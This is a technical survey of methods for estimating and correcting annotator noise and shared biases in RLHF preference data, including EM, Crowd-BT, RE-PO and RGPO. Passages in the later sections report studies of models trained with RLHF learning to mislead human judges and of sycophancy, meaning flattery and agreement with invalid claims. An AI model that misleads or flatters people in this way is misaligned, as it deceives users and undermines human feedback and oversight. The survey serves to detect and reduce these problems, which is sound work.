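Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the method for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. With two possible labels and one noise rate ρ per annotator, it works like this:

1. Guess the clean label of each comparison by majority vote.
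2. Estimate each annotator's noise rate as the share of their labels that contradict the guesses.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each label is correct. Every vote for a response multiplies its odds by (1 − ρ)/ρ.
4. Re-estimate the noise rates, counting a label with a 30% chance of being wrong as 0.3 of an error. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the rates settle.

Suppose three annotators with noise rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 label the same large set of comparisons. Measured against the majority vote, their rates appear to be 0.07, 0.11 and 0.25, which overestimates the first annotator's rate and underestimates the other two. When the first annotator disagrees with both of the others, this counts as an error, but the first annotator is right in 59% of these cases. Three more rounds of EM bring the estimates to 0.07, 0.13 and 0.30, and further rounds move them gradually to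 the true values. Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way to find the maximum-likelihood estimates.

Like agreement rates, the method counts sincere disagreement over close calls as error and depends on annotators erring independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to use such a model. A trainer can first infer the clean labels and then train on them, which is simpler, or estimate the noise rates while training. The paper finds that the second often performs better, possibly because it also uses the content of the items.

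### Crowd-BT for comparisons

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to preferences. Its Crowd-BT model gives every object a score and every annotator a noise rate ρ. It uses the noisy-label likelihood, with the difference between two objects' scores as the margin, but treats ρ as unknown. The fitting procedure alternates between optimizing the scores and optimizing the noise rates, holding the other set fixed each time. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with ρ = 0 for everyone if annotators are better than chance on average.

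They tested this on 100 simulated objects, with 100 annotators who gave 4,000 labels in all. The table shows the share of object pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Average annotator accuracy | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at ρ = 0 | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold pairs per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
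| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

In the last row, Crowd-BT without gold pairs found nearly the right ranking, but in reverse order. Reversing all the scores and replacing every ρ with 1 − ρ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the starting point or outside evidence can determine which of the two solutions the fit reaches. Five gold pairs per annotator were enough to select the correct order, even though they give only a very rough estimate of each annotator's rate.

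Annotators didn't need to label the same pairs. When each of 4,000 pairs had a single label, the correlation between annotators' estimated and true accuracy was about 0.95, and Crowd-BT ranked up to 95.5% of object pairs correctly. Collecting the same number of labels on only 200 pairs, 20 per pair, raised the correlation slightly to 0.97 but lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly to about 80%.

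The gains were smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 annotators which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 judgments on 491 documents. Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 67.0% for Bradley-Terry trained on majority votes. Crowd-BT's estimated error rate was zero for about half the annotators. Since the average annotator gave only 20 judgments, many of those estimates are probably too low, and shrinking them towards the pool average would help.

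### When the labels can identify the rates

Single labels were enough in the simulation because each object appeared in about 80 comparisons, so different annotators' judgments of it could be compared. In reward-model data, most responses appear only once or a few times. If each comparison also has only one label, the Dawid-Skene method fails because it uses each label as the best guess of its own clean label and so estimates every annotator's error rate as zero.

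*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. If the model learns general patterns, it will agree more often with careful annotators than with careless ones. The paper shows that this works when each annotator labels enough items, annotators are better than chance on average, and the model is flexible enough to learn the right answers without also fitting the wrong ones. In a test on small photographs with 100 simulated annotators and one label per image, the method nearly matched a version given the true noise rates. On real annotations of objects in photographs, with nine labels per image, its F1 score was 0.451, compared with 0.447 for ordinary EM and 0.433 for majority voting.

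The main risk is that the reward model memorises its training labels. Its predictions would then match every annotator's labels, and every estimated noise rate would be close to zero. Khetan and colleagues avoid this in their proof by using fresh data at each step. A trainer can do much the same by splitting the comparisons into five parts and checking the labels in each part against a reward model trained on the other four. All labels on the same pair should go in the same part.

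Even a model that generalises perfectly may leave the overall level of noise undetermined. An annotator's labels depend only on the product of the reliability, 1 − 2ρ, and the distance of the clean preference probability p from ½. Suppose two annotators judge many similar pairs and prefer A 74% and 66% of the time. Their noise rates could be 0.20 and 0.30 with p = 0.9, or 0.10 and 0.23 with p = 0.8. Both cases fit the labels equally well, and in both the first annotator is 1.5 times as reliable as the second. Dawid and Skene's method avoids the ambiguity by assuming that p is always 0 or 1. Crowd-BT can reduce it because each object has one score that must fit all its comparisons. A reward model is much more flexible, so the trainer needs either comparisons with near-certain answers or a separate measurement of the average noise rate.

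### RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies EM to language models trained directly on preferences. It learns a noise rate for each annotator during training, processing the labels in batches.

It first calculates the probability w that each recorded label is correct. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p and the annotator's estimated noise rate is ρ, then

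w = p(1 − ρ) / [p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ].

If an annotator has an accuracy of 0.7 (ρ = 0.3) and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.8, then w = 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90. If the model instead gives that choice a probability of 0.2, then w = 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.37.

The second step updates the model with the weighted loss

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).

With w held fixed, this pushes the preference margin by w − p, exactly as the noisy-label likelihood does. In the example the push is 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary loss. Cao and colleagues write that when w is close to 0, the loss turns training towards the opposite choice. With the DPO loss that can't happen for an annotator who is better than chance, because w is always larger than p. In that case the label still pulls towards the recorded choice, but very weakly.

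Finally, RE-PO updates the annotator's accuracy, 1 − ρ. In the exact algorithm, the new accuracy is the average of w over all the annotator's labels. To save time, the practical version uses only the current batch and moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the batch average. If an annotator has one label per batch, the estimate depends on the equivalent of only about 19 recent labels, so it will fluctuate a lot. Averaging over the whole dataset is better for a large crowd.

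#### The recovery theorem

Cao and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to an annotator's true accuracy from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning its probabilities already equal the true clean preference probabilities. It also assumes that these probabilities aren't all exactly ½. Under those conditions, the likelihood of the annotator's labels has a single peak as a function of accuracy, and the update stops only at that peak.

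Calibration is a demanding assumption, because the true preferences are what training is supposed to learn. Suppose careful people choose the better response 80% of the time and an annotator's true ρ is 0.10. The estimate of ρ will converge to 0.20 if the model predicts a 90% preference for the better response, and to 0 if the model has learned the annotator's recorded frequency of 74%.

To test whether annotator accuracy could be recovered, Cao and colleagues randomly flipped labels at known rates in copies of a preference dataset and trained a model with half a billion parameters. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct. With one simulated annotator, the estimated accuracy closely followed the true accuracy. With two, they flipped only one annotator's labels. As they added flips, that annotator's estimated accuracy fell while the other's stayed stable. However, random flips are the easiest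 kind of error to recover because they give the model no false pattern to learn.

#### Results on benchmarks

The main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives win percentages, adjusted for answer length. IPO, SimPO and CPO are alternatives to DPO that also train on preferences directly. The first four rows use datasets based on UltraFeedback, and the last uses MultiPref.

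| Training method | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| DPO on MultiPref | 28.8 | 31.8 | 36.7 | 41.1 |

RE-PO improved every result. Cao and colleagues also tried the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO* on the UltraFeedback data. It scored 28.1 with Mistral and 37.3 with Llama, slightly worse than plain DPO in both cases.

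The first four rows don't test annotator weighting, because those datasets don't identify annotators and RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. Only MultiPref, with 227 identified annotators, tests individual noise rates. The gains there were 3.0 and 4.4 points, compared with 7.0 and 3.3 for DPO with a single rate on the other data. Cao and colleagues didn't run RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared rate, so the improvement may come entirely from discounting individual labels that are implausible under the model.

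The results also depend on the starting accuracy, which shouldn't matter according to the theorem. Mistral's 35.5 came from starting at 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave between 30.9 and 31.4, which cuts the gain over plain DPO from 7.0 points to less than 3. On MultiPref, a higher starting value also moved most annotators' final estimates closer to 1, as would be expected if the labels determine annotators' relative reliability much better than their overall level of reliability.

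### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead estimate reliability before training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), applies Dawid and Skene's model to three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. RGPO then trains on the most probable label for each comparison and drops comparisons where that label is a tie.

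The estimates come from MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, which have four annotations each. The mean estimated accuracy of the 227 annotators was 0.646, and most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Because the score averages over three labels, guessing would give about 0.33, so 0.646 doesn't translate into a noise rate of 0.354. RE-PO estimated accuracies close to 1 for most of the same annotators. The two methods define accuracy differently, so a score means little without the model that produced it.

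Huang and colleagues found that most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, which made their estimates unstable. Without shrinkage, RGPO can therefore discount annotators merely because they labelled few comparisons.

RGPO also weights each comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gives a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split gives 0.59, and a 2–2 split gives 0.50. Even the most extreme weights differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the theoretical values of labels with noise rates of 0.10 and 0.45 differ by a factor of 64.

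With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the full method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but with Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. For Llama, Huang and colleagues also tested the method's two parts separately and compared the full method with removing annotations that people had marked as unsure or as guesses.

| Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
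|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 43.7 | 35.6 |
| Weighting only | 42.5 | 35.8 |
| Removing unsure annotations | 45.2 | 36.1 |
| Re-estimated labels only | 45.4 | 37.5 |
| Re-estimated labels and weighting | 46.6 | 38.3 |

Most of the gain came from the re-estimated labels. Weighting helped a little when added to them, but weighting alone did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard. One-point differences could easily be due to chance, since a win rate near 45% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points.

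The re-estimated labels may help mainly by removing close comparisons. The share of ties rose from 12% under equal voting to 29% under RGPO, which left about a fifth fewer comparisons to train on. No experiment separates the effect of dropping those ties from the effect of choosing better winners. Removing unsure annotations did almost as well on Arena-Hard without estimating anyone's reliability, though it helped less on AlpacaEval 2.

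Huang and colleagues also used 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. They treated each position in the annotation record as a separate annotator, grouping all first annotations together, all second annotations together, and so on. These six proxies had estimated accuracies from 0.479 to 0.699 and somewhat different scoring patterns. RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard result with DPO from 35.0% to 36.7%. This improvement can't have come from knowing who was reliable unless the same people usually filled the same positions.

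### Self-confirmation

When a reward model's predictions are used to estimate annotators' noise rates, the model's biases can be counted as annotator errors. Suppose the model gives the longer answer a 0.9 probability of being better, although the shorter one is better in 30% of pairs. An annotator who never errs will agree with the model 70% of the time and get an estimated noise rate of (0.9 − 0.7)/0.8 = 0.25, while one who always picks the longer answer will get a rate of 0. When the accurate annotator correctly chooses a shorter answer, the estimated probability that the label is right will be only 0.25.

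Whether further rounds correct this depends on how many annotators share the bias. In an idealised case, the model can fit the pairs where the shorter answer is better separately from the rest. If half the annotators are careful and half always choose the longer answer, EM settles on an even split for those pairs and attributes no noise to either group. If three-quarters always choose the longer answer, ordinary training would give that answer a probability of 0.75. EM instead gives it a probability of 1, with a noise rate of 0.30 for the careful annotators and 0 for the others. This solution has a higher likelihood than the one from ordinary training, so more data or better optimisation won't fix it. The same process can lower the estimated reliability of people who sincerely hold a minority preference.

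Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could trust wrong labels if it started from a badly misaligned model. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but adding random label flips can't reveal this problem, because the flips don't favour any particular kind of answer.

Gold questions are the best check if they include cases where a likely bias gives the wrong answer, such as pairs where the shorter response is clearly better. If annotators with high estimated noise rates do well on those questions, the error is probably in the model. The trainer should then use the gold-question rates and collect more labels on that kind of comparison.

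### Applying the methods to reward models

RE-PO and RGPO both train language models directly, and their papers report win rates rather than the accuracy or calibration of a separate reward model. In earlier work, Zhang and Kashima (2022), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, use a learned reward function to smooth the estimates of a crowd-preference model, and report that the approach works on Atari game data.

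RE-PO's equations apply unchanged to reward model training, with p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward model's margin for the pair. A new reward model gives almost every pair a margin near zero, so w is just the annotator's assumed accuracy and the first updates add no information about the noise rates. The trainer should therefore keep those rates fixed until the reward model predicts held-out labels clearly better than chance.

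RGPO needs more adaptation because it replaces four votes with one winner and drops likely ties. This removes the evidence that people were divided, which makes the learned reward differences too large. Its reliability estimates can still be useful as starting values, but the reward model should train on the individual labels with the noisy-label likelihood.

A reasonable procedure is to start with the pool's average noise rate from gold questions, train a reward model, and estimate each annotator's rate on comparisons that the model hasn't seen. The trainer then shrinks these estimates, multiplies all the reliabilities (1 − 2ρ) by a common factor so that their average matches the gold questions, and trains again. Khetan and colleagues got substantial improvements with only two rounds of their method. If the rates are still changing much after a few rounds, the labels probably can't determine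 them, and one shared rate is safer.

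## When annotators make the same mistakes

When annotators share a bias, such as mistaking long answers for thorough ones, estimates based on agreement overstate their reliability. The theory excludes this case by assuming independence, a term that refers to two different assumptions.

### Two meanings of independence

Scott and Zhang's error bound requires the first assumption, that each annotator labels a separately drawn sample. Their remedy of giving annotators different items is practical for preference data, because a language model can generate as many response pairs as a project needs.

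Ignoring this assumption makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) splits the variance of a combined corrected label into two parts. One comes from the clean label, which is the same for everyone who labels the item, and the other from the annotators' errors. Only the second shrinks as more people label the item.

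Suppose careful people would agree on each pair, and the first response is better half the time. Three labels from annotators with ρ = 0.3 are worth 0.48 clean labels if they are on different pairs, but only 0.36 if they are on the same pair. With ρ = 0.1, the figures are 1.92 and 0.84, so repeating labels on a pair wastes more when the annotators are more accurate. The effective clean sample size is too high for data with repeated labels because it adds up the value of every label.

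The other assumption is that annotators make mistakes independently given the clean label, so one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. According to Hanada and Futami, correcting for known noise rates doesn't require this assumption, but their methods for estimating unknown rates and for setting the best weights do.

*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), which analyses errors in human coding of texts, notes that assuming annotators err independently essentially limits errors to pure mistakes or inattention. Clicking the wrong button fits that assumption, but being swayed by a confident tone doesn't, because the same tone is likely to sway other people too. Giving annotators different pairs doesn't help, since the bias affects every pair.

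### Why adding annotators stops helping

Suppose m annotators label the same pair, each annotator's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/m].

As m grows, this falls towards s²r rather than zero. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, expresses the same result as an equivalent number of independent judges, m/[1 + (m − 1)r], which never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.2, ten annotators are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, and the limit is five.

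Nobody has directly measured r for human preference annotators, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). In their example, 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200 who share working conditions, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group would make them equivalent to only 48 independent raters. For panels of language models acting as judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.206, which made ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.391. The correlation may be different for people.

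Correlated errors are a smaller problem than shared bias, because errors that vary randomly from pair to pair still average out over many pairs. A bias pushes in a consistent direction, so more data only reinforces it in the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case where 20% of labels come from people whose state of mind raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The pooled preference then shifts by 3 points, whatever the correlation. If the two answers would otherwise be equally preferred, this shift creates a reward difference of 0.12. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model (τ = 0.1), reinforcement learning will multiply the odds of such answers by 3.3. They propose psychological strain from annotation work as the cause. There is little direct evidence for this in preference labelling, but the arithmetic applies to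 any shared bias.

### How a shared bias distorts the rates and weights

Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Annotators 1 and 2 are always right when the longer response is better, and guess when the shorter one is better. Annotator 3 is wrong on 25% of each kind of pair. All three have a noise rate of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.5.

If their errors were independent, the agreement term 2a − 1 would be 0.25 for any two of them. It is 0.25 for the pairings that include annotator 3. But annotators 1 and 2 agree whenever the longer response is better and half the time otherwise, which is 75% agreement and a term of 0.5. The three-annotator formula then gives these reliabilities:

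- annotators 1 and 2: √(0.5 × 0.25/0.25) = 0.71
- annotator 3: √(0.25 × 0.25/0.5) = 0.35

The weights are proportional to the squares of these values, so annotator 3 gets a quarter as much weight as each of the others, despite being equally accurate and the only one without the bias.

Correcting the loss then strengthens the bias. Annotators 1 and 2 choose the longer response 75% of the time, and annotator 3 does so 50% of the time. If a reward model has so far learned to use only length, ordinary training on the pooled labels gives the longer response a 67% chance of being better. Using the estimated rates in both the loss and the weights raises this to 81%, although the correct probability is 50%. Knowing the true noise rate of 0.25 doesn't help, because using it with equal weights gives (0.667 − 0.25)/0.5 = 83%. The correction assumes that errors have pulled preferences towards 50–50,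 so it moves every preference further from it, including any that the errors created.

Votes on a single comparison have a similar problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of them correlated, in which a rule that assumes independence picks the wrong label despite using the correct error rates, because it double-counts the correlated votes. For example, two annotators with ρ = 0.25 who always make identical mistakes each get a log-odds weight of 1.10. Together they outvote a third annotator with ρ = 0.15 and a weight of 1.73, although the second of their two votes adds no information.

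Dependence between annotators isn't always this damaging. Hanada and Futami tested their method on photographs with labels from three people each, reduced to a choice between animals and vehicles. They estimated the noise rates from the labels alone, with no guarantee that the errors were independent. Adjusting a classifier's probabilities to the corrected labels made them more accurate against the reference labels, whereas adjusting them to the raw labels made them less accurate. However, little in a photograph of a truck would mislead everyone in the same direction, the way a well-written wrong answer does.

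### Biases that human raters share

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, a language model rewrote responses to add the feature while changing as little else as possible, and three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People therefore mildly disliked most of these features in isolation, but they favoured lists about as often as the reward models did.

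The reward models' training labels had some of the same leanings. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The raw length difference can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which chosen responses were only 2.87 words longer on average. These figures from ordinary preference data don't separate bias from quality, since a list or a longer answer may be better.

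Annotators may also share a bias toward confident answers, though the evidence for this is less direct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with advice from an AI system, and followed the advice more often when the system's certainty was high. Certainty explained 21% of the variation left after other factors, while whether the advice was correct explained 50%. Following confident advice is reasonable if it is more often correct, so not all of this effect is error. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, lists confident and longer answers among those that voters may favour regardless of quality.

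In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with claims in the user's message. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
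|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so the last row is the best evidence of bias. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured them. The bias therefore depends on who the annotators are and what task they are given. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice contained significantly more emotional validation than the rejected ones. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery to otherwise similar answers, people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

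Annotators may also favour answers that match their own views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this is one source of the apparent preference for answers that agree with users, because people who write prompts and then judge the answers bring the same misconceptions to both tasks. Such a bias would make annotators with varied opinions disagree with each other, but if most of them held the same mistaken belief, it would bias their labels in the same direction.

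*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after RLHF. For question answering, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When most people accept a wrong answer, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to accept it. If each of five people independently has a 65.1% chance of accepting it, the majority will do so 77% of the time.

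More recent studies of explanations support this. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), only half the AI's answers were correct, and seeing its reasoning or a later explanation made people accept more of its answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that much of the extra reliance on AI predictions occurred when the predictions were wrong. These experiments asked people whether to trust a single answer, so their error rates may not apply to choices between two answers.

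### Detecting shared errors

The most direct test is to give many annotators the same gold questions and count how often they err together. If two annotators each miss 25% of the questions and their errors are independent, they should miss the same question about 6% of the time. For annotators 1 and 2 in the example, the rate would be 12.5%. On 200 shared questions, that is 25 joint errors instead of the expected 12 or 13, which is strong evidence of dependence. On 50 questions, it is about 6 instead of 3, which could easily be luck, so a small test should combine the counts from many pairs of annotators.

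Questions that everyone gets wrong are especially informative about whether errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine language models erred on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Annotators can also err together because some questions are harder for everyone, so the trainer should check what the missed questions have in common. In the example, annotators 1 and 2 err together only when the shorter response is better.

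High agreement on ordinary comparisons doesn't rule out a shared bias. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench* that raters may agree because they respond to the same surface cues, which can be only loosely related to quality. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for human and AI annotation, therefore tracks the probabilities of two explanations for agreement, correct labels and shared bias, and uses them to decide whether to collect more judgments.

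A shared bias can also show up in the trained reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and response length of about 0.27 to 0.37 for several public reward models. Part of such a correlation may be legitimate, so it is more useful to compare a model trained with equal weights and one trained with estimated weights on the same responses than to look at a single value. If the correlation is higher with the estimated weights, they probably favour annotators who like long answers.

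Comparing a reward model's accuracy on contrasting sets of comparisons gives a similar check. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) added an artificial length bias to the labels and traced it using a "concise" set of 2,629 pairs and a "verbose" set of 3,492. A reward model that is much more accurate when the preferred answer is the longer one has probably learned a length bias.

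### Reducing the effect of a shared bias

The trainer can measure and correct a shared bias with gold questions chosen to oppose it. For length, the shorter response should be clearly better in half of these questions. The trainer can then order every pair by length instead of display position, so that the two classes are "longer is better" and "shorter is better". Annotators 1 and 2 each have noise rates of 0 and 0.5 for these classes, respectively. The general correction for unequal rates turns their 75% preference for longer responses into (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0 − 0.5) = 50%, which is correct. This works even if every annotator has the bias, because correcting for known rates doesn't require independent errors. But it assumes that a response ten words longer misleads people as often as one three times as long.

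A bias feature in the model can take the size of the difference into account. If L is a response's length, the predicted probability that annotators prefer A becomes

σ(r(A) − r(B) + b(L_A − L_B)),

and the trainer drops the length term after training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) adds a linear length term of this kind to the reward loss and also balances the training sample by length.

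The labels alone can't determine b. Adding c × L to every reward and subtracting c from b leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the same data fit a pool that overvalues length and a pool that values it correctly. Giving each annotator a separate b shows who favours length more than the others, but measuring how far the whole pool is off requires the opposing gold questions.

Another option is to train on counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the chosen response is preferred to a padded, vague or otherwise biased version of the rejected one. The reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did.

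Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised long answers while training a language model with reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter, but overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers recommend tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user together, on both the trained model's responses and the original test data.

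A more varied pool of annotators reduces correlation. In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, replacing five groups of 200 with 50 groups of 20 would raise the equivalent number of independent raters from 48 to 345. Variety also helps counter biases that come from people's own opinions, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, it should also help to have the answers judged by people who didn't write the prompts. None of this removes a bias that nearly everyone has, so a project that gives annotators different pairs should still include some gold questions that they all answer.

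## When the chance of error depends on the comparison

Using a single noise rate for each annotator assumes that errors are equally likely on every comparison. But people make more mistakes when two responses are almost equally good, when the responses are long, or when judging them takes specialist knowledge. The rate in the loss is then too low for hard comparisons and too high for easy ones, even if it matches the annotator's average error rate.

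Learning theorists call this instance-dependent noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes it as typical of preference data. The paper estimates noise rates from 3.6% for the human labels in HelpSteer to 47.8% for SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. At 47.8%, a label would be worth 0.2% of a clean one, so the SHP figure probably includes many close calls counted as errors.

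### Flips and sensitivity

The main alternative to a fixed flip rate ρ gives each annotator a sensitivity β, like the β in the *B-Pref* benchmark. The annotator picks the lower-reward response with probability σ(−β|r(A) − r(B)|), which is 50% when the rewards are equal and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows.

| Reward difference | β = 1 picks the worse response | β = 0.5 picks the worse response | Equivalent ρ for β = 0.5 | (1 − 2ρ)² |
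|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.246 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.62 |
| Average rate, equal numbers of each | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.176 | 0.42 |

An annotator with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their 38% is all close-call randomness, and their noise rate is zero. The fourth column gives the flip rate that would turn this person's choices into those of the annotator with β = 0.5. For a reward difference d, it solves

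1 − 2ρ = (2σ(βd) − 1) / (2σ(d) − 1).

The equivalent reliability is close to β when the responses are nearly equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. A trainer who uses the average rate gives every label from the less sensitive annotator a value of 0.42, which is too high for close comparisons and too low for clear ones.

Using the average error rate in the loss is more harmful. If the trainer corrects this annotator's labels with ρ = 0.176, the estimated reward difference is 0.39 when the true difference is 0.5, and it grows without limit when the true difference is 4.

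An annotator's average error rate also depends on the pool of responses being compared. In a worked example with normally distributed rewards, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds that the same annotator picks the better response 67.5% of the time in one pool and 77.8% in another whose rewards are twice as spread out. A trainer who calculated noise rates from those figures would give the annotator two and a half times as much weight in the more varied pool. Rates measured on one batch may therefore be wrong for the next if different language models wrote the responses.

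To use the sensitivity model, the trainer replaces the ordinary loss with −log σ(βΔ), using each annotator's own β. At a margin of 0, a label pushes the margin by β/2 under this loss and by (1 − 2ρ)/2 under the noisy-label likelihood. Both pushes are smaller for less reliable annotators, so the loss needs no extra weights. The two losses differ most when the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one. At Δ = −5, the push is 0.46 with β = 0.5 but only 0.01 under the noisy-label likelihood with ρ = 0.25. The sensitivity model does not account for misclicks on easy pairs, so a misclick there counts as strong evidence that the rewards are wrong.

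Annotators both misjudge close pairs and misclick on easy ones. A model that covers both errors gives the recorded choice a probability of (1 − 2ρ)σ(βΔ) + ρ. Estimating both β and ρ for each annotator takes more data, so a reasonable compromise is to fit a separate β for each annotator and one small ρ for the whole pool.

The labels determine only the ratios between annotators' sensitivities (β), because doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged. The trainer therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β of trusted experts to 1.

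### What survives uneven noise

Uneven noise does less harm to a model's choice of winner than to its reward differences. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip probability f take any value below 0.5 for each item, as long as it doesn't depend on the clean label. If careful people prefer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability q, where

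q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

Since 1 − 2f is positive, p and q are on the same side of ½. A classifier that learns to predict the recorded majority therefore predicts the clean majority. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2f, with f taken from the noisiest item.

This works only for the ½ threshold. Suppose a project wants the pairs on which more than 90% of careful people agree. If f = 0.05, those are the pairs with a recorded share above 0.86, but if f = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.74. A trainer who sees a recorded share of 0.80 can't tell whether the pair qualifies without knowing f.

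The order of preference strengths can change too. A 90% preference with f = 0.3 appears in the labels as 66%, while a 75% preference with f = 0.05 appears as 72.5%. Menon and colleagues show that the order stays the same if noise peaks at p = ½ and never rises as preferences get stronger, which they consider a reasonable model of human annotation. Errors that follow the sensitivity model meet this condition, but it fails when an annotator errs more on medical prompts than on code at the same preference strength.

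*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also allows the recorded majority to be wrong on some items. If the labels are wrong or nearly uninformative on a share ε of items, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2. Given enough labels, training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most about ε, so no correction can do much better in the worst case. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

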